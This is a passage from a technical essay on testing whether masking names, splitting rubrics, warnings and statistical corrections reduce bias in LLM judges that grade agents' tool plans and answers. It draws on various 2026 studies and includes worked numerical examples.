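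This pattern helps explain the other experiments. When models judged selections of ready-made sentences, the label was the main clue to who had made them, and removing it left no clear self-preference on average. The medical answers contained many other clues, so removing the label had almost no effect. Synonyms hid a few of the clues in the wording, but even a complete rewrite kept the answer's opinion.

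A program can't mask the opinions in an answer without hiding what the judge has to assess. Suppose a model rates a certain drug as the best treatment for a condition. It will recommend the drug when it answers the question and approve of that recommendation when it judges the answer. Replacing the drug's name with DRUG_A might stop the judge from agreeing with itself, but it would also remove the information needed to assess whether the advice was safe.

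Some human readers also doubt the labels they are given. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), some people suspected that AI had written a comment labeled as human-written because it seemed too polished. Some thought a person had written a comment labeled as AI-written because it contained typos or emotional language.

A more direct remedy for self-preference is to use a judge that did not write any of the answers, as Mahbub and Feng recommend. A different model from the same company may not be independent enough. Ansari and colleagues found that judges from the same family ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each model's judgment of its own answer, so they say it can't show whether the second model shares the preference. But if the second model had been neutral, the figure would have been about half as large, around 0.6,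 so the second model must have favoured its relative's answers nearly as much as the model that wrote them did.

Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several families and reporting each judge's results separately. Giving judges a list of criteria was not a substitute, since self-preference averaged 1.22 places with five criteria on the full set of questions and 1.26 places without them on a sample of 100. Scoring each criterion separately is a different remedy. Judges from other families can still make the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer. In Roytburg and colleagues' comparisons, judges often chose wrong answers written by other models.

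## How to test whether a mask improves the verdict

Masking nearly always changes some verdicts, but the new verdicts may be worse. The score-drop measures from the database experiments, for example, show how far scores move but not whether they become more accurate.

A mask can make verdicts more stable without making them more accurate. Suppose a judge accepts or rejects plans on a criterion that does not depend on names. If it accepts a plan under one set of names and rejects it under another, exactly one of those verdicts is wrong. So if 18% of plans get different verdicts under the two sets of names, at least 9% of all the verdicts are wrong. A mask that cuts the 18% to 6% lowers that minimum to 3%, but the actual error rate could still rise, because the judge may now give some plans the same wrong verdict both times.

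Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) found a case where removing a bias did this kind of damage in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*. They gave judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations and source labels when comparing two answers. In 100 of their pairs, both answers were correct, but the answer that had citations omitted or weakened a necessary step in its support. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs.

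Without an instruction to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer every time. With the instruction, it chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and otherwise declared a tie. Under the strictest instruction, a stress test that pushed judges towards ties, it chose the complete answer only 11% of the time. The judges almost never chose the weaker answer, and they still recognised at least 93% of clearly wrong answers. A developer who checked only for biased choices and obvious errors would not have noticed that the complete answer was winning less often.

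A form of masking worked much better. A model first rewrote each answer as a record of its conclusion, supporting steps and any gaps in support, without the citations. A judge then compared the records. Five judges chose the complete answer 96.5% to 100% of the time, at 5.3 to 5.9 times the price of a single call. But the first model may have done part of the judging, since it had to list the gaps.

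### Renaming the tools

Testing a mask on tool plans requires four measurements: how often verdicts change when the names change, how many planted faults the judge finds, how well a model can guess the hidden names, and how often the verdicts match human judgments. The judge, criterion and settings should be the same with and without the mask.

To measure how often brand names change the verdict, a developer can use a program to swap the brands in each plan for others and have the judge grade both versions. The developer then repeats the test with the mask on. Some verdicts will change by chance, so the judge should also grade a sample of unchanged plans twice.

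That chance variation can be large. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) replaced the names on job applications with a single marker, which made the male and female versions identical. Their scores still differed in 17% of pairs, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

A placebo is useful too. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) includes meaningless source labels in its tests of judges. The equivalent for tools is to swap one set of made-up brands for another. If that swap changes as many verdicts as replacing famous brands with made-up ones, the brands' fame is probably not causing the changes.

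The plans should include faulty ones with impressive names. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four chatbots rated automated defenders of computer networks. A poor defender labelled "optimal" often scored at least as high as the truly optimal one.

### Planting faults

To measure sensitivity, the developer makes one structural change to a sound plan and keeps the original as a control. The change could swap two dependent steps, remove a prerequisite or replace a step with an unrelated one. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) makes similar changes to medical reasoning. The developer must add the fault before masking, so that both versions of the judge grade the same plan.

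Faults should not be easy to find from their position. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) makes four faulty copies of each of 720 maths solutions, with a different type of error in each copy. When the error is a wrong number in the reasoning, it goes near the middle, so a judge can't find it by reading only the first or last step.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why a test should include the fault-free originals. A program handled customer-support requests correctly, and Mohammadi planted single faults in copies of its work, such as a refund without an eligibility check. Four of the six fault types left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of those faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the originals just as often, so it was not detecting the faults.

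Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

Δ = (share of faulty copies flagged) − (share of their originals flagged).

Δ was zero on those four types for the judge that saw only the reply. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, Δ was 1, the highest possible value. A smaller model flagged 99% of all the faults but also every sound run, so its Δ was about zero.

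When the judge rejects a plan, its reason should also be correct. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) counts an explanation as correct only if it identifies the planted error. This criterion would catch a judge that behaves as GPT-4 did on scrambled plans, when it rejected nearly all of them and rarely gave a correct reason.

### Guessing the hidden names

Swapping brands does not reveal every leak. If a plan contains Stripe's term `payment_intent`, the term remains when the program changes the brand in the tool names. The judge may recognise Stripe in both versions and give both the same biased verdict.

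To measure leakage, the developer gives a model the masked plan and a list of possible names, and asks which name belongs to each placeholder. The judge's own model is a good choice because it has the same training as the judge. The guessing should happen in a separate session from the judging, since a question about names could draw the judge's attention to them.

The result needs a baseline, because always guessing the most common vendor will sometimes be right. If g is the share of correct guesses and b is the share that this simple strategy would get right, one measure of leakage is

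(g − b) / (1 − b).

Suppose the most common vendor made 30% of the tools, and the model names the right vendor for 44% of them. Always guessing the most common vendor would score 30%, so the leakage is 0.14/0.70, or 20% of the possible improvement over that baseline. Guesses about a tool's vendor and its function need separate scores, because a mask meant to hide brands can leave functions visible.

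A model that can guess a masked name when asked may not do so while judging, so the developer should compare the judge's errors on plans where the guesses were right with its errors on the rest. If the judge favours famous vendors only in plans where their names were guessed correctly, leakage through the mask is the likely cause.

### Comparing verdicts with human labels

Planted faults may differ from agents' real mistakes, so the test also needs ordinary plans that people have labelled. The labellers should not know the judge's verdicts or which plans contain planted faults. They should see unmasked plans, but famous brand names may sway them too. One solution is to show half the labellers the original brands and the other half swapped brands.

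When people compare two plans, the plans should appear in random order. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, asked volunteers to choose between formatted and plain versions of 30 answers. One volunteer chose "Response 1" every time. Because the order was random, those choices were split almost evenly between the two formats, and Soumik excluded them.

To find out which version of the judge is more accurate, people need to label only the plans on which the two versions disagree, because when the verdicts match, both are right or both are wrong. Estimating either version's overall accuracy also requires labeling a random sample of the other plans. Labels that validated the unmasked judge are not enough to validate the masked one, because masking can cause new errors, as it did for the judge that misread reasoning with placeholders.

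### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100 sound plans and 100 faulty ones. Swapping the brands changes 18% of the judge's verdicts when names are visible and 6% when they are masked. The judge detects 80% of the faults when names are visible and 71% when they are masked.

These figures are not enough to tell which version is more accurate, because they leave out false alarms (sound plans that the judge wrongly rejects). Suppose the judge rejects 20 sound plans when it sees the names. The table shows three possible results for the masked judge.

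| Judge | Faults detected | False alarms | Accuracy | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names visible | 80 | 20 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Masked, same false alarms | 71 | 20 | 75.5% | 0.51 |
| Masked, fewer false alarms | 71 | 11 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Masked, far fewer false alarms | 71 | 5 | 83% | 0.66 |

With the mask, the judge misses nine more faults, so the mask has to prevent nine false alarms to keep accuracy the same. In all three masked rows, 6% of verdicts change, but accuracy ranges from 75.5% to 83%.

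Accuracy weights missed faults and false alarms equally. In the last row, the mask adds nine missed faults and removes 15 false alarms, so it is worth using if a missed fault is less than 15/9, or about 1.7, times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm wastes ten minutes of a developer's time and a missed fault takes an hour to repair, the errors take up about 23 hours with names visible and 30 with the mask. If both kinds of error take ten minutes, the mask reduces the total from 400 minutes to 340.

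The choice also depends on how common faults are in practice. If π is the share of plans that are faulty, the mask in the last row is cheaper when

0.09 × π × (cost of a missed fault) < 0.15 × (1 − π) × (cost of a false alarm).

If only 5% of plans are faulty, the mask is worth using unless a missed fault is at least 32 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who tests on equal numbers of sound and faulty plans, without adjusting for the real fault rate, could reject a useful mask.

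With 200 plans, chance could also explain some of the differences. Suppose the masked judge in the last row misses 12 faults that the unmasked judge caught, but catches three that the unmasked judge missed. It also corrects 17 false alarms and adds two. The judges then disagree on 34 plans, and the masked judge is right on 20 of them. McNemar's test, which compares two methods using the cases where only one is right, gives a p-value of about 0.39, so the three-point gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

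When tested separately, the fall in detection has a p-value of about 0.04, and the fall in false alarms has a p-value of about 0.001. The mask probably did change the judge's verdicts, but the two effects largely cancel out. Soumik estimates that even with 400 comparisons, a test like this can reliably detect only differences of at least 4 to 5 points or so.

### Averaging over several renamings

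A verdict may depend on which placeholder each tool gets. To reduce this effect, a program can mask the same plan several times with different random placeholders and average the judge's scores.

Suppose each score is the plan's long-run average, plus an effect of the particular placeholders with variance σₐ², plus random variation between runs with variance σₑ². If the two effects are independent, the variance of the average is

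- (σₐ² + σₑ²)/k for k different renamings, each graded once
- σₐ² + σₑ²/k for one renaming graded k times.

If the variance between renamings (σₐ²) is 0.03 and the variance between repeated gradings of the same renaming (σₑ²) is 0.01, a single score has a variance of 0.04. Averaging four gradings of one renaming reduces the variance only to 0.0325. Averaging one grading from each of four renamings also takes four calls but reduces it to 0.01, which halves the standard deviation.

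Averaging scores across masks cannot restore information that every mask removes or correct a bias that all the placeholders share, such as one caused by their length. Verdicts without scores can be combined by majority vote, but this helps only on plans that the judge usually gets right. Taking the majority of five independent votes raises an 80% chance of detecting a fault to 94%, but lowers a 40% chance to 32%.

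No published experiment appears to have averaged a judge's verdicts over renamings. Popov suggests averaging over several models and runs to reduce the effect of filenames. Mohammadi took a vote over three runs on unmasked text and found no measurable benefit. The vote caught 84.3% of faults, compared with 85.7% for a single run. But repeating the same prompt can't reduce the effect of the names in it, so averaging over different renamings might work better.

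The program can also use random brand names instead of bare placeholders, so the judge reads `norvet_get_invoice` in one version and `pellic_get_invoice` in another. This keeps the tool names readable and hides only the real vendor.

### Splitting the rubric

Giving each criterion its own judge makes it possible to test whether a mask removes the right information. For example, one judge could assess the order of the steps without seeing names, while another sees the names and assesses whether each tool suits its task. The developer plants one kind of fault at a time and shows the plan to both. If the rubric is split correctly, the results should look like this:

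| Change to a sound plan | Judge of order, names hidden | Judge of tools, names visible |
|---|---|---|
| Two dependent steps swapped | rejects | accepts |
| Unsuitable tool | accepts | rejects |
| Different brand, same function | accepts | accepts |

If the judge that grades step order misses swapped steps, it should grade the same plans again with the names visible. If it then finds the swaps, the mask hid information it needs; otherwise, the mask is not the problem. The judge that grades tools should also be tested with and without the mask, because it may favour famous brands even though there is good reason to show it the names.

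The judge's instructions have to stay the same in these comparisons, because a developer who adds a mask and rewrites the rubric at the same time can't tell which one changed the result. Mohammadi gave a judge every step of the agent's work but asked only about the final reply. On faults that did not affect the reply, Δ was 0.69, compared with 1 when the judge was told to check every step.

Splitting can also increase false alarms. If a plan has to pass both judges, and each independently rejects 5% of sound plans, together they reject nearly 10% of them.

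### Telling the judge to ignore the names

Telling a judge to ignore an identifier is easier than masking it, but the identifier stays visible. Hoffstedde and colleagues compared the two approaches by giving five models 60 Japanese-style résumés under 12 pairs of male and female names, for a total of 43,200 gradings. Women's names raised the overall score by 0.16 points on a scale of 1 to 10. Telling the models to disregard the name and gender reduced this to 0.14, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Replacing the name removed almost the whole effect.

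The mask was bound to succeed on this measure, because it made the two versions identical. The study did not test whether masked scores were better at identifying good candidates. It also found, unexpectedly, that GPT-4o refused to grade 42% of the applications that contained the marker `[PRIVATE_PERSON]`. A developer should count refusals and unusable answers as well as wrong verdicts.

A warning worked much better in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* by Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026). The judge had to choose between a correct answer and a wrong one with invented citations, such as a study by "Dr. Smith at MIT". In one version, the prompt warned the judge about this bias. In another, the judge reviewed its verdict for bias and decided again. The table shows how often the judge chose the correct answer.

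| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Review of its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The citations always supported the wrong answer, so a judge that marked down every answer with citations would also have done well. To rule this out, the test would need pairs in which the correct answer has the citations. Similarly, an instruction to ignore tool brands needs testing on both good and bad plans that use famous tools, in case the judge starts to penalise plans for using them.

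The two studies' results may differ because a warning can help a judge recognise a suspicious citation, whereas a candidate's name contains nothing suspicious. Either way, a developer can try an instruction in minutes and run it through the same four tests as the mask.

### Scoring criteria separately

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reduced self-preference without hiding anything. They selected pairs of answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal. They then measured how often a judge consistently chose its own answer and subtracted how often it consistently chose a given answer when neither was its own.

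Four judges with a strong preference for their own answers chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The majority of the five choices decided the verdict. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges could still recognise clearly better answers. Asking for written reasoning sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

Most of the improvement came from one model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. The other three must have improved by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the study calculated the overall figure. Separate criteria can be used alongside a mask, and they still help when an answer's style reveals its author, since no mask can hide style completely.

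Soumik compared nine strategies for LLM judges, one of which was a plain prompt as the baseline. The others were:

- judging twice with the answers in the opposite order
- a vote of three runs by one model
- a vote by models from different companies
- a rubric with five criteria
- written reasoning before the verdict
- a reference answer
- two combinations of these methods.

None of these strategies hid names. The most successful was the cheaper combination, in which the judge used the rubric, reasoned in writing and saw the answers in both orders. On 400 comparisons, it raised agreement with human labels by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 71.0%, the highest overall. Written reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points. These three gains remained significant after correction for multiple tests. None of the strategies that the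 paper reports in detail significantly improved GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A judge can agree with people more often and still become more biased. In a separate test, Soumik padded answers to make them longer. Under the successful combination, Gemini 2.5 Flash's net preference for the longer version rose from 24 to 36 points, and GPT-4o's rose from −4 to 28. The test used only 50 pairs, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, but the result is a reason to measure bias and accuracy separately.

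### Correcting the average

If a developer only needs to know how many of an agent's plans are faulty, statistics can correct for the judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's error rates from examples that people have also labelled, then uses them to adjust its results. If the judge flags a share p of all plans, detects a share s of faults and wrongly flags a share f of sound plans, the estimated share of faulty plans is

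(p − f) / (s − f).

In the worked example, s is 0.80 and f is 0.20 when names are visible. If the judge flags 32% of an agent's plans, the estimated share of faulty plans is (0.32 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 20%. This estimate requires no mask, but it doesn't show which plans are faulty.

The adjustment can fail when names affect the judge's verdicts on some agents more than others. Suppose 20% of both agents' plans are faulty, and the judge detects 80% of the faults. Agent A uses famous tools, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of its sound plans. Agent B uses in-house tools, and the judge wrongly flags 30% of its sound plans. If the developer uses the average false-alarm rate of 20% for both, the estimated share of faulty plans is about 7% for A and 33% for B. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing error rates between models without justification.

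Separate labels for each agent would solve this but cost more. A mask that made the error rates similar across agents would make it safer to share them. It could also make the estimates more precise if it increased s − f, because dividing by a larger difference magnifies random error less. This difference is Δ, which rose from 0.60 to 0.66 in the best case of the worked example.

### Training on renamed pairs

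A developer could also train a judge to ignore names by giving it several copies of each plan, with different tool names but the same correct verdict, and penalising it for scoring the copies differently. The training data would also need to include faulty plans, as well as requests for a particular tool, since the name matters in those requests.

No published study seems to have trained a judge of tool plans this way, and the nearest evidence is discouraging. Yin and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to detect four biases in judges' verdicts. When three judges received its feedback on three biases it had not been trained on, their accuracy fell in five of nine cases. The feedback also made all three judges less consistent when the order of the answers changed, even though the model had been trained to detect order bias. A judge trained on renamed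 tools would therefore need testing on unfamiliar names and on other cues, such as length.

### Checks that need no judge

A program can check much of a plan's structure without any of these remedies. In the contact-centre format, it can confirm that each step's dependency list contains only earlier steps and includes every output mentioned in the instruction.

A program can also enforce known rules about order, such as checking eligibility before issuing a refund. Mohammadi's program used eight rules about the order of calls, their inputs and similar matters. It caught all 200 faults of four types and raised no false alarms on 100 sound runs. It missed all 100 faults of the other two types, in which the agent unnecessarily repeated one lookup instead of making another, or invented a promise in the final reply.

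An additional rule that required a fixed sequence of calls caught all 50 of the wrong lookups, but it also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that had passed the original eight rules. A sequence that suits one program may be too strict for an agent that solves the task in a different order, so the rules should specify only which steps must come before others.
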